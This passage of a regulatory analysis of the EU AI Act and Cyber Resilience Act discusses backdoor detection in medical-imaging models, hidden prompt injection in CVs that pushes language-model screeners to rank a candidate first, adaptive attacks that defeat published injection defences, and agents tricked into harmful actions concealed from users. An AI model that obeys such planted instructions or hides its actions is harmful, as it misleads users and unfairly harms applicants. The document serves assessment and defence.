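The assessor can also look for traces of poisoning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two established methods for medical images. Both examine the internal values that a trained network produces for each training image. The spectral method looks for images whose values deviate from those of other images with the same label along one dominant direction. Clustering sorts images with the same label into groups, since marked images labelled "healthy" may form a separate group from images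 that really are healthy. Both methods need the training data and these internal values, so the provider is better placed to run them than a notified body.

A sensible assessment would check the detector as well as the model. The assessor would plant a trigger in a copy of the training set, without telling the team that runs the detector, and see whether the team finds it. Success would show only that the detector catches triggers of that type. Researchers have designed triggers for medical images that work through the image's frequencies instead of a visible mark, and have measured how well these get past existing defences.

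The attacker in this example must also put the mark on a particular patient's image, which requires access to the hospital's equipment or archive. The attack is therefore harder than the training results alone suggest, and the hospital's ordinary security can help stop it.

### A CV with hidden text

Some job applicants already hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, analysed 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Some of the hidden text was white on a white background, and some was too small to see. In one of the study's two datasets, the flagged share was 0.6–0.8% in the years up to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

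More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions to the software, only extra content such as lists of skills. Some applicants were already using this trick in 2019 to get through keyword searches. This is a problem for detectors that look for instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 CVs in total, too many to be of use to a recruiter.

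Methods that compare what a person sees with what the software extracts worked better. About 86% of the faster detector's flags were correct, as were about 93% of the slower one's. A check of 100 randomly chosen CVs that both had cleared found no hidden text. The faster detector's false flags often came from decorative elements or leftovers from file conversion, so an employer who automatically rejected flagged applicants would turn some away because of their CV template.

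How much a sentence added to a CV helps the candidate depends on the other applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two language models ranked ten CVs for an IT support job, over 100 rounds with one manipulated CV. The added sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first.

| Manipulated CV, with an instruction to rank it first | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
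|---|---|---|
| All ten equally experienced: average places gained | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| All ten equally experienced: rounds in which the CV moved up | 85% | 60% |
| Less experienced applicant in a mixed pool: average places gained | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Less experienced applicant in a mixed pool: rounds in which the CV moved up | 93% | 46% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage almost vanished once about 80% of equally experienced applicants had added such a sentence. An assessor who manipulates every CV in the test could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is safe. The experiment covered one job and two models, neither among the strongest of 2026, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other tools. An assessor can still reuse the design by running the same pool of CVs with and without the hidden text, varying the number of manipulated CVs, including hidden skills as well as commands, and counting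 the places gained.

The better reading of Article 15(5) is that an applicant can be an "unauthorised third party", because permission to submit a CV does not include permission to change how the tool judges it. A provider could argue that an applicant who submits a CV has done nothing unauthorised, but the article would then leave out most indirect prompt injection.

A defence can look much stronger in a test than it is. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested two defences for a CV screener, using 104 synthetic documents and nine ways of hiding text. With filters that removed suspicious content, 16.7% of the attacks still worked. The second defence enclosed the CV in a marked block and told the system to treat the contents purely as data, and no attack worked. But the screener was a simulation that looked for commands only outside the marked blocks, so no instruction inside a block could have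 worked. A real language model reads everything in one stream and may follow such an instruction anyway.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested defences like these on real models. They chose 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its own safety rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. Their automated methods proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

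Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text much as Barach's block does, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% under the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four filters that screen text for injections let through 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human testers together succeeded in all of them.

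Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Job applicants have far fewer resources. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, they know that employers use automated screening but cannot see or query the system. A filter that a well-equipped laboratory can beat might still stop most applicants' attacks, and Article 15(5) requires measures to suit the circumstances. But someone could develop an attack phrase on a publicly available model and post it online, and thousands of applicants could paste it into their CVs.

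Attacks that work on one AI model often work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

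Newer models have replaced most of these, and some resist attacks better. In a rerun of the successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues also made attacking easier than it usually is in practice, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But each attack got only one turn, so participants could not build on the agent's reply.

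Several research groups now treat adapting attacks to the defence as a normal part of testing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the tester starts with known attacks and, where simpler stages fail, ends with ten rounds of changes aimed at the particular defence. One defence showed noticeable weaknesses only in that last stage, so a shorter test would have missed them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents that browse the web in three settings: an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, an attacker who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, and an attack that reuses pages that worked on another agent. An assessor of the CV-ranking tool could adopt all three settings with few changes.

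Because filters and training so often fail, Dziemian and colleagues call for designing the whole system to limit what an agent can do and to keep untrusted text from influencing what it does next. For example, the CV-ranking tool's model could score each CV separately, so that hidden text in one cannot lower another applicant's score, and could have no ability to send emails or change files. An assessor can verify such limits by inspecting the design, which gives more confidence than any number of failed attacks. Applicants could still inflate their own scores, so the model must also be tested.

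### What can a pass mean?

If X-ray software misses 2% of tumours in a large, representative sample, a hospital can expect it to miss about 2% in similar patients. A security test cannot support such a forecast, because attackers search for an input that defeats the system and then reuse it.

Persistence makes an attacker much more likely to succeed. If independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, that chance passes 50% after 139 attempts and 99% after about 920. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some targets are harder than others. But for every model in the competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

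Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The value of a pass therefore depends on who attacked the system, what they knew and how long they kept trying. A pass is almost no evidence of security if the provider's own staff spent an afternoon running a list of old attacks, but it is real evidence, though not proof, if skilled outsiders who knew the defence spent weeks trying to break it.

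A security claim should therefore state its limits. For the CV-ranking tool, it might read (the figures are invented): "In October 2027, four outside testers who knew how version 3.1 filters CVs spent 40 hours each trying to move a weak candidate into the top five. They succeeded in 12 of 600 attempts, all with hidden lists of skills." An employer could learn from this that a recruiter should look closely at the skills of shortlisted candidates, which a statement that the tool meets Article 15(5) would not show.

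Graded claims need no change in the law. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that the provider's instructions for use must already describe the system's robustness and cybersecurity, including limitations. The paper also presents a diagram that breaks a broad claim about robustness into smaller claims and links them to evidence about particular defences. A notified body could use such a diagram to see which attacks nobody had tried.

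There are good objections. Skilled testers are expensive, and a small provider may not be able to find or afford them. Customers may ignore everything except the CE marking, which has no grades. Providers could also test against a weak attacker and advertise the good result. The standard could address this by setting a minimum attacker strength for each type of system. For a CV tool, the minimum could be a tester who knows the defences and can run repeated trials. Detailed results might also help attackers, but a provider can publish success rates without publishing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing tools and only a small set of attacks on a freely available model, and gave the full data to the British and American governments' AI security institutes.

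A claim should also have an end date, because a new attack can make it false even if the product hasn't changed. But under the Act, a biometric system's AI certificate can last four years, and the declaration for the CV-ranking tool does not expire. Spotlighting dates from 2024, and Nasr and colleagues had broken it by October 2025. A one-year limit would be a reasonable start for systems that read text from strangers, with an earlier retest if someone publishes an attack on the same kind of defence. prEN 18282 has a heading for events in a system's life that trigger new tests. If the final standard counts only product changes as triggers, a provider could keep citing a test long after applicants had learned how to get past the defence it covered.

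## When does compliance with general cybersecurity law count for an AI system?

From December 2027, most software sold in the EU will have to meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, whether or not it contains AI. Under Article 12 of that Act and the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, meeting these requirements also counts as meeting the security requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions are satisfied. One is that the provider shows the level of protection Article 15 requires, so ordinary security evidence will rarely be enough.

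### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that a company supplies on the EU market and that can connect to a device or network. A product includes its remote data processing, which is software that the manufacturer runs elsewhere, or has others develop for it, and that the product needs for one of its functions. If a phone app sends photos to its manufacturer's server for analysis, the server software is part of the product.

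Part I of Annex I deals with the product itself. It requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks and adds thirteen more specific requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they are relevant. The product must, for example:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale;
- have secure default settings;
- keep out unauthorised users;
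- protect the confidentiality and integrity of data;
- give attackers few ways in, and limit the damage if they succeed.

Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. It must list the product's software components, fix weaknesses without delay, test the product regularly, publish information about what it has fixed, and give outsiders an address for reporting problems. These duties last for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Commission published guidance on the law in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, repeating the same test at intervals does not satisfy the testing duty. The manufacturer has to review whether new threats call for new tests.

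The law sorts products into classes, which determine who checks them.

| Class | Examples | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, network management systems, connected toys that talk or film | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
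| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | A notified body, or a certifier under a suitable scheme |
| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards | A certifier, if the Commission makes certification compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

Only a product's core functionality determines its classification. A CV-ranking tool with a built-in browser window is still an ordinary product, even though browsers are in class I.

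Manufacturers must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of actively exploited vulnerabilities and of severe incidents affecting a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. Two law firms describe how far the duty extends. Jones Day (2026) notes that it covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting a product.

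It is unclear whether hidden text in CVs counts as active exploitation of a vulnerability. The law requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Employers do not permit applicants to manipulate the ranking, but someone who pads a CV with invisible keywords may not be a "malicious actor". If they are, a provider covered by the law must report the first successful case within 24 hours of learning of it.

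The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Its main requirements follow on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to the CV-ranking tool. The 2026 amendment changed the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's guidance "changes no obligation and no date", according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law.

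### AI systems outside the Cyber Resilience Act

The X-ray software cannot use the shortcut because Article 42(3) of the AI Act applies only to systems within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 2 of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes all products to which the Medical Device Regulation applies. Even if the provider voluntarily met every requirement in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, it would still have to prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly. Evidence of meeting those requirements might persuade a notified body, but it would have no special legal effect.

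The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes in vitro diagnostics, motor vehicles covered by the general vehicle safety regulation, certified aviation products, ships' equipment, and products developed exclusively for defence or national security. It does cover machinery. Since machinery moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to a robot's safety camera, so the camera's manufacturer doesn't need compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to count towards Article 15. The manufacturer must still comply with both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation.

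Whether the cybersecurity law covers the CV-ranking tool depends on how the provider delivers it. In December 2025, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) used cloud-based recruitment software as its main example of a product covered by both laws. However, Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's later guidance, an app that the user downloads and installs is a product with digital elements, while a web application that the user reaches only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functionality of such a product. Many recruitment tools probably work entirely in a browser and so fall outside the cybersecurity law.

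If the provider supplied the same tool as a desktop program or browser extension, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover both the tool and the ranking model on the provider's server. This is odd, since the applicants, the model and the hidden text would be the same either way. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to follow it. A bank that builds a CV tool for its own personnel department is also outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because it does not supply the tool to anyone, although the AI Act still treats the bank as a provider.

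### The three conditions

Suppose that the provider sells the CV-ranking tool as a desktop program. Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

1. the product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I;
2. the manufacturer's processes meet those in Part II;
3. the EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

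The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 42(3), which refers back to these conditions. According to recital 19, the purpose was to make the existing rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The rule covers cybersecurity only, so the provider must still prove accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

Taylor Wessing's account mentions only the first two conditions, which makes the shortcut look much more generous than it is. If those two were enough, a provider could satisfy Article 15 without considering the AI model separately. The third condition means that the provider must still show that the system has the level of protection Article 15 requires.

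The wording is awkward because a declaration of conformity is a short signed statement that cannot demonstrate much by itself. Annex V of the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to include details such as the product's name, the standards used and any notified body involved, but not test results. The sensible reading is that the declaration must expressly cover Article 15 of the AI Act and that the technical documentation must contain the evidence.

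It is also unclear whether a declaration can cover only part of Article 15. Article 12(1) requires all three conditions to be met, which suggests that a provider either meets the whole requirement or gets no benefit. Under recital 19, however, the benefit applies "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements. On that reading, a provider could rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act for password protection and prove resistance to data poisoning separately. The Commission may clarify this, since Orrick reports that future guidance could address how the two laws interact.

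The provider does save some paperwork, because it can include the cybersecurity risk assessment in its AI Act risk assessment, keep one technical file and sign one declaration for both laws.

### Which procedure applies

As a rule, the AI Act's procedure under Article 43 also covers the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. For the CV-ranking tool, that procedure is internal control, meaning the provider checks its own work. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows this for ordinary products, so neither law requires an outside body to examine the tool's security. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body may check both sets of requirements if the authority that designated it also assessed it against the Cyber Resilience Act's criteria for such bodies.

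Article 12(3) makes an exception for important and critical products. Without it, a product could avoid an outside security check because it was also a high-risk AI system that its provider was allowed to assess. For example, AI software might manage a telephone network and serve as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Under the AI Act, its provider uses internal control. But network management systems are important products in class I, so a notified body must check compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or one of the permitted alternatives. The provider assesses everything else itself.

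The exception may have a gap because it applies only where the AI Act's internal control procedure, in Annex VI, would otherwise be used. A toy maker that lawfully assesses its own product follows the procedure in toy law instead. Read literally, the exception would not apply to a talking toy with high-risk AI, even if the maker had ignored every cybersecurity standard. That conflicts with recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, where the legislators state that the general rule should not reduce assurance for important products. A court might fill the gap.

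### Do the general requirements cover attacks on a model?

Annex I does not mention data poisoning or adversarial examples, but its most general terms are broad enough to include them. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a backdoor in a trained model is clearly such a flaw. Annex I also requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, whatever their technical cause.

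The specific requirements fit attacks on AI systems less well. One requires protection of data, commands and programs against changes "not authorised by the user". An applicant who submits a CV with hidden text has not changed anything in the employer's system, because the file already contained the text when it arrived. Someone who poisons training data does alter data, but usually before the product exists, on the computers of the provider or a supplier. According to Orrick's summary, the Commission's guidance does not count a manufacturer's internal development systems as remote data processing, so they are not part of the product. The manufacturer must still consider security risks during development and take care when using other companies' components, a category that should include pre-trained models.

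The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities raises the opposite problem. In the large public competition described earlier, each language model was vulnerable to at least one attack. If susceptibility to prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, a strict reading would keep every product built on such a model off the market. The guidance is more workable because it accepts that some risk will remain. Where the available measures are insufficient, however, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the CV-ranking tool, that could mean removing the option to reject applicants automatically.

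Recital 51 is the best evidence that attacks on models are covered. It states that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's behaviour, "including AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A recital creates no duty of its own, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions. Together, recital 51 and the third condition make it hard to defend the narrow reading, under which conventional security would be enough.

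Some conventional cybersecurity requirements also work well for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and to reduce the impact of an incident. Both requirements support restricting what an agent can do, which is the approach Dziemian and colleagues favour. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise want providers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the language model. For example, if a recruitment agent also drafts rejection emails, the program that sends them could require a recruiter's approval.

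### What a conventional file would leave out

A provider could prepare a respectable security file for the CV-ranking tool without ever testing the model. The table shows what that file might contain and what would be missing.

| Requirement | Conventional evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | A scan for outdated software libraries | Whether hidden text moves a CV up the ranking |
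| Protection from unauthorised access | Attempts to break into administrator accounts | Attacks by applicants using the normal upload form |
| Integrity | A digital signature on the model file | Whether someone poisoned the training data before the provider signed the file |
| Confidentiality | Encryption of stored CVs | Whether repeated queries reveal whose CVs the model learned from |
| List of components | Names and versions of software libraries | Where the training data came from and who could change them |
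| Security updates | Proof that updates install correctly | How often the old attack still works after retraining |

Every item in the middle column is useful, but the file would still fail the third condition because Article 15(5) expressly covers attacks on the model. A provider that relied on a summary omitting that condition could still sign the declaration in good faith, and under internal control no one outside the provider would check for the mistake.

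According to Nannini and colleagues, ETSI is writing seventeen standards for the Cyber Resilience Act that cover particular product categories, such as operating systems, browsers and firewalls. Recruitment software is not among the categories. Once such a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, but not with Article 15 of the AI Act.

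The draft AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, by contrast, leaves out conventional security. The most reliable approach for the provider of the desktop CV tool is therefore to use the Cyber Resilience Act for conventional security and prEN 18282, once it is final, for attacks on the model. If the Commission cites prEN 18282, the provider will have a presumption of conformity for attacks on the model even without the shortcut, which will then matter less.

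### Certification under the Cybersecurity Act

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, providers can also show compliance through the EU Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, which set up a framework for European security certificates. ENISA drafts a certification scheme at the Commission's request, and the Commission adopts it. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate or statement covers them.

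This option does not depend on the Cyber Resilience Act's scope, so it could help the providers of the X-ray software and the browser-based CV tool, who cannot use the shortcut.

A suitable certification scheme is hard to find. In January 2026, the EU still had none written specifically for AI systems. The Commission adopted the first EU scheme, EUCC, in January 2024, more than four years after asking ENISA to prepare it. EUCC builds on the Common Criteria, an international method by which laboratories test a product against security claims written in advance. Its typical users are manufacturers of chips and smartcards. An AI provider could in principle write a claim about resistance to poisoned data, but EUCC was not designed for AI and gives laboratories no instructions for testing such a claim. ENISA has also published advice on the security of autonomous agents, but following it does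 not earn a provider a certificate. Nannini and colleagues describe this advice as compatible with prEN 18282 but not identical to it.

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act with simpler procedures and a default period of twelve months for developing a scheme, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. The Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal. Even if work on an AI scheme began in January 2027 and took only twelve months, the scheme would not be ready until after the rules for the CV-ranking tool had started to apply. It could still be ready by August 2028, when the rules for the X-ray software start to apply.

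### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's existing standard for AI security, EN 304 223, covers much of what a conventional file leaves out. Its thirteen principles apply from a system's design to its retirement, and it divides the work among developers, the organisations that operate systems, and those that control the data. The principles include assessing threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, protecting models and training data, checking suppliers, testing before release, monitoring behaviour in use, and securely disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life.

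Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it. The standard is also not part of ETSI's series for the Cyber Resilience Act, although its number is similar.

The standard is still useful while prEN 18282 remains a draft. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could use it to find threats that its ordinary security team missed, then record the tests in the technical documentation. Because the standard is a baseline for many kinds of AI, the provider would still have to decide how many places a manipulated CV may gain before the tool is too insecure to sell.

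## How is an AI system shown to be reliable enough?

Most of the X-ray software's mistakes will involve no attacker. It will miss a tumour because the tumour is small, the image is blurred, or the patient differs from those in the training data. Before sale, the provider has to show that such mistakes are rare enough. Under the AI Act, the provider also has to work out how rare that is.

### What the Act requires

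Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, but the Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission told the standards bodies that accuracy means the system's capability to perform its intended task. The provider chooses the metrics, justifies them in the technical documentation, and declares both the metrics and the levels achieved in the instructions for use.

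Under Article 15(4), a system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans among the possible solutions. For example, the X-ray software might refuse to analyse a badly exposed image and tell the radiologist why. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A CV-ranking tool that learned from recruiters' choices of whom to interview would partly be learning from its own earlier rankings, because recruiters mostly interview the people it put at the top.

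According to the risk management rules in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which shows the text in force since July 2026, the provider must test the system before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A probabilistic threshold allows some errors but limits how often they may occur. The provider must set the threshold before the test so that it cannot choose one to fit the result. However, it does not have to lodge the threshold with anyone, so for the CV-ranking tool, the only proof that the threshold was set first is the dates in the provider's own file.

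The Act gives no figure for how reliable an AI system must be. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Suppose the provider tests two versions of the X-ray software on the same 1,000 images, 100 of which show a tumour. The figures are invented.

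| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 900 healthy images | 40 | 10 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Recall (share of tumours found) | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 69% | 86% |

Both versions are 95% accurate, but Version B misses four times as many tumours. A provider who reports only accuracy treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the acceptance threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each one turns a value judgement into a technical setting.

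A provider can make the judgement explicit by counting each missed tumour as several false alarms. If a miss counts as 20 false alarms, Version A scores 240 penalty points and Version B 810. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that anyone who sets such a factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health service, which some ethicists reject. The objection is serious, but a provider that names no factor must still decide how suspicious an image has to look before the software raises an alarm, and that setting trades misses against false alarms.

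Combined scores make the trade-off between types of error harder to see. The F-score, for example, merges precision and recall into one number, with a parameter that shifts the emphasis between them. The parameter's effect is non-linear, so an auditor who sees only the score would struggle to work out which errors the provider was trying to avoid. The Act requires separate accuracy figures for particular groups of people but does not expressly require separate figures for each metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behind the group figures also supports reporting each metric separately. A provider already has these figures, so reporting them takes almost no extra work.

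The choice of test images matters just as much. One image in ten showed a tumour in the invented test, but in a screening programme it might be one in a hundred. Among 10,000 people screened, Version A would find 90 of the 100 tumours and raise 440 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. Its accuracy would be 95.5%, whereas a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Even this calculation favours Version A, because it assumes that tumours in the screening programme are as easy to see as those in the test.

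A test set can also have the right proportion of women and the right proportion of black patients and still include hardly any black women. The more characteristics a provider tries to represent in combination, the more images it needs. Someone has to decide which combinations matter most, and estimates of the system's performance will be less reliable for patients in the others.

The CV-ranking tool has no agreed set of correct rankings to be tested against. The provider could compare its rankings with recruiters' past decisions, but a tool that matched those decisions perfectly would also reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. The provider could instead compare the rankings with applicants' later performance at work, but employers know this only for the people they hired. An employer can learn very little from a declared accuracy of 90% unless the provider says which comparison it used.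 Some useful tests don't require correct rankings. The provider can change a CV's layout, or shuffle the order in which the tool receives the applicants, and count how often the ranking changes.

### What a test result can prove

Version A got 950 of 1,000 images right, but another 1,000 images would give a slightly different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. One common method, the Wilson interval, puts the lower and upper limits at

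(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 950 out of 1,000, the limits are about 93.5% and 96.2%. If the provider repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The interval for the share of tumours found is much wider, because only 100 of the images showed a tumour. Finding 90 of those 100 gives an interval of about 82.6% to 94.5%, so the provider cannot rule out that the software misses one tumour in six.

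This affects how the provider should write its threshold. If the threshold is "finds 90% of tumours", Version A passes. If the lower limit of the interval must be at least 90%, Version A fails, because it would have needed to find 96 of 100 tumours. In a test with 1,000 tumours, 919 would be enough. The Act's phrase "probabilistic thresholds" covers both. The stricter threshold is better because a provider that runs a larger test can pass with a lower detection rate, whereas a bare percentage makes it easier to pass a small test by luck.

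Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. Software that really finds 90% of tumours has about a 2.4% chance of finding 96 or more out of 100. If the provider tests 20 such versions, each on a new set of 100 images, the chance that at least one finds 96 or more is about 38%. The technical documentation should therefore list the failed tests along with the successful one.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more testing. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is roughly 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a provider needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

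No provider will establish a miss rate as low as one in 10,000 for tumours on X-rays. If one image in 100 shows a tumour, testing on 30,000 tumours would require three million images, and radiologists miss tumours far more often than once in 10,000. Such a low failure rate matters more for a product like the AI combustion controller in a gas boiler. If a million boilers each started ten times a day, one dangerous failure in 10,000 starts would mean 1,000 dangerous failures a day.

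Engineers deal with this through design as well as testing, for instance by adding a separate sensor that shuts off the gas when it detects carbon monoxide. If the controller fails less than once in 10,000 starts, the sensor fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the failures are unrelated, both fail less than once in 100 million starts. It would be impractical to demonstrate such a low rate by testing the complete boiler. But the calculation is invalid if one event, such as a power surge, can disable both parts, so an assessor should look for shared causes of failure before accepting it.

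### What breaks the calculations

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and come from the population in which the system will work. Tests of medical software often break both assumptions.

Several images of the same patient are not independent, because a tumour that is hard to see in one is probably hard to see in the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per patient and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a patient. With 1,000 images from 250 patients and a *ρ* of 0.5, the test is only as precise as one with 400 independent images. The interval around 95% then widens to 92.4–96.7%.

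Leaked test data are harder to correct for. If some of a patient's images are in the training set and others are in the test set, the software may do well because it has already learned that patient's anatomy. Splitting the data by patient avoids this, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the test set is then harder to balance by image features. A developer can also leak information by repeatedly adjusting the software until it does well on the same test set. An assessor can guard against both problems by testing the software on images that the development team has never had.

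A high detection rate in a small group is weak evidence that a system is reliable for that group. Suppose the test includes five tumours in patients under 40 and the software finds all of them. The provider can truthfully report a 100% detection rate, but the true miss rate could be as high as 45%. To show a miss rate below about 10%, the test would need 29 such tumours, and the software would have to find them all. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, and test data are often scarcest for these groups.

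The most serious problem is that an AI system can perform worse at a hospital whose data it wasn't trained on. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

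Part of the explanation is that pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training sites, and a neural network could tell almost perfectly which site an image came from. Recognising the hospital therefore helped to predict the disease, but only at those two sites. Newer models may generalise better than those in this 2018 study, but a random sample from the training hospitals would still hide this kind of weakness, however large the sample. The X-ray provider should therefore keep all the images from several hospitals out of training and report the test results for each hospital. Five such hospitals are still a small sample of Europe's hospitals, even if they supply 100,000 images.

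A high average accuracy can also hide frequent errors when one decision depends on many answers. If the CV-ranking tool reads each CV correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it misreads at least one CV in about 60% of hiring rounds with 30 applicants.

### Robust against what?

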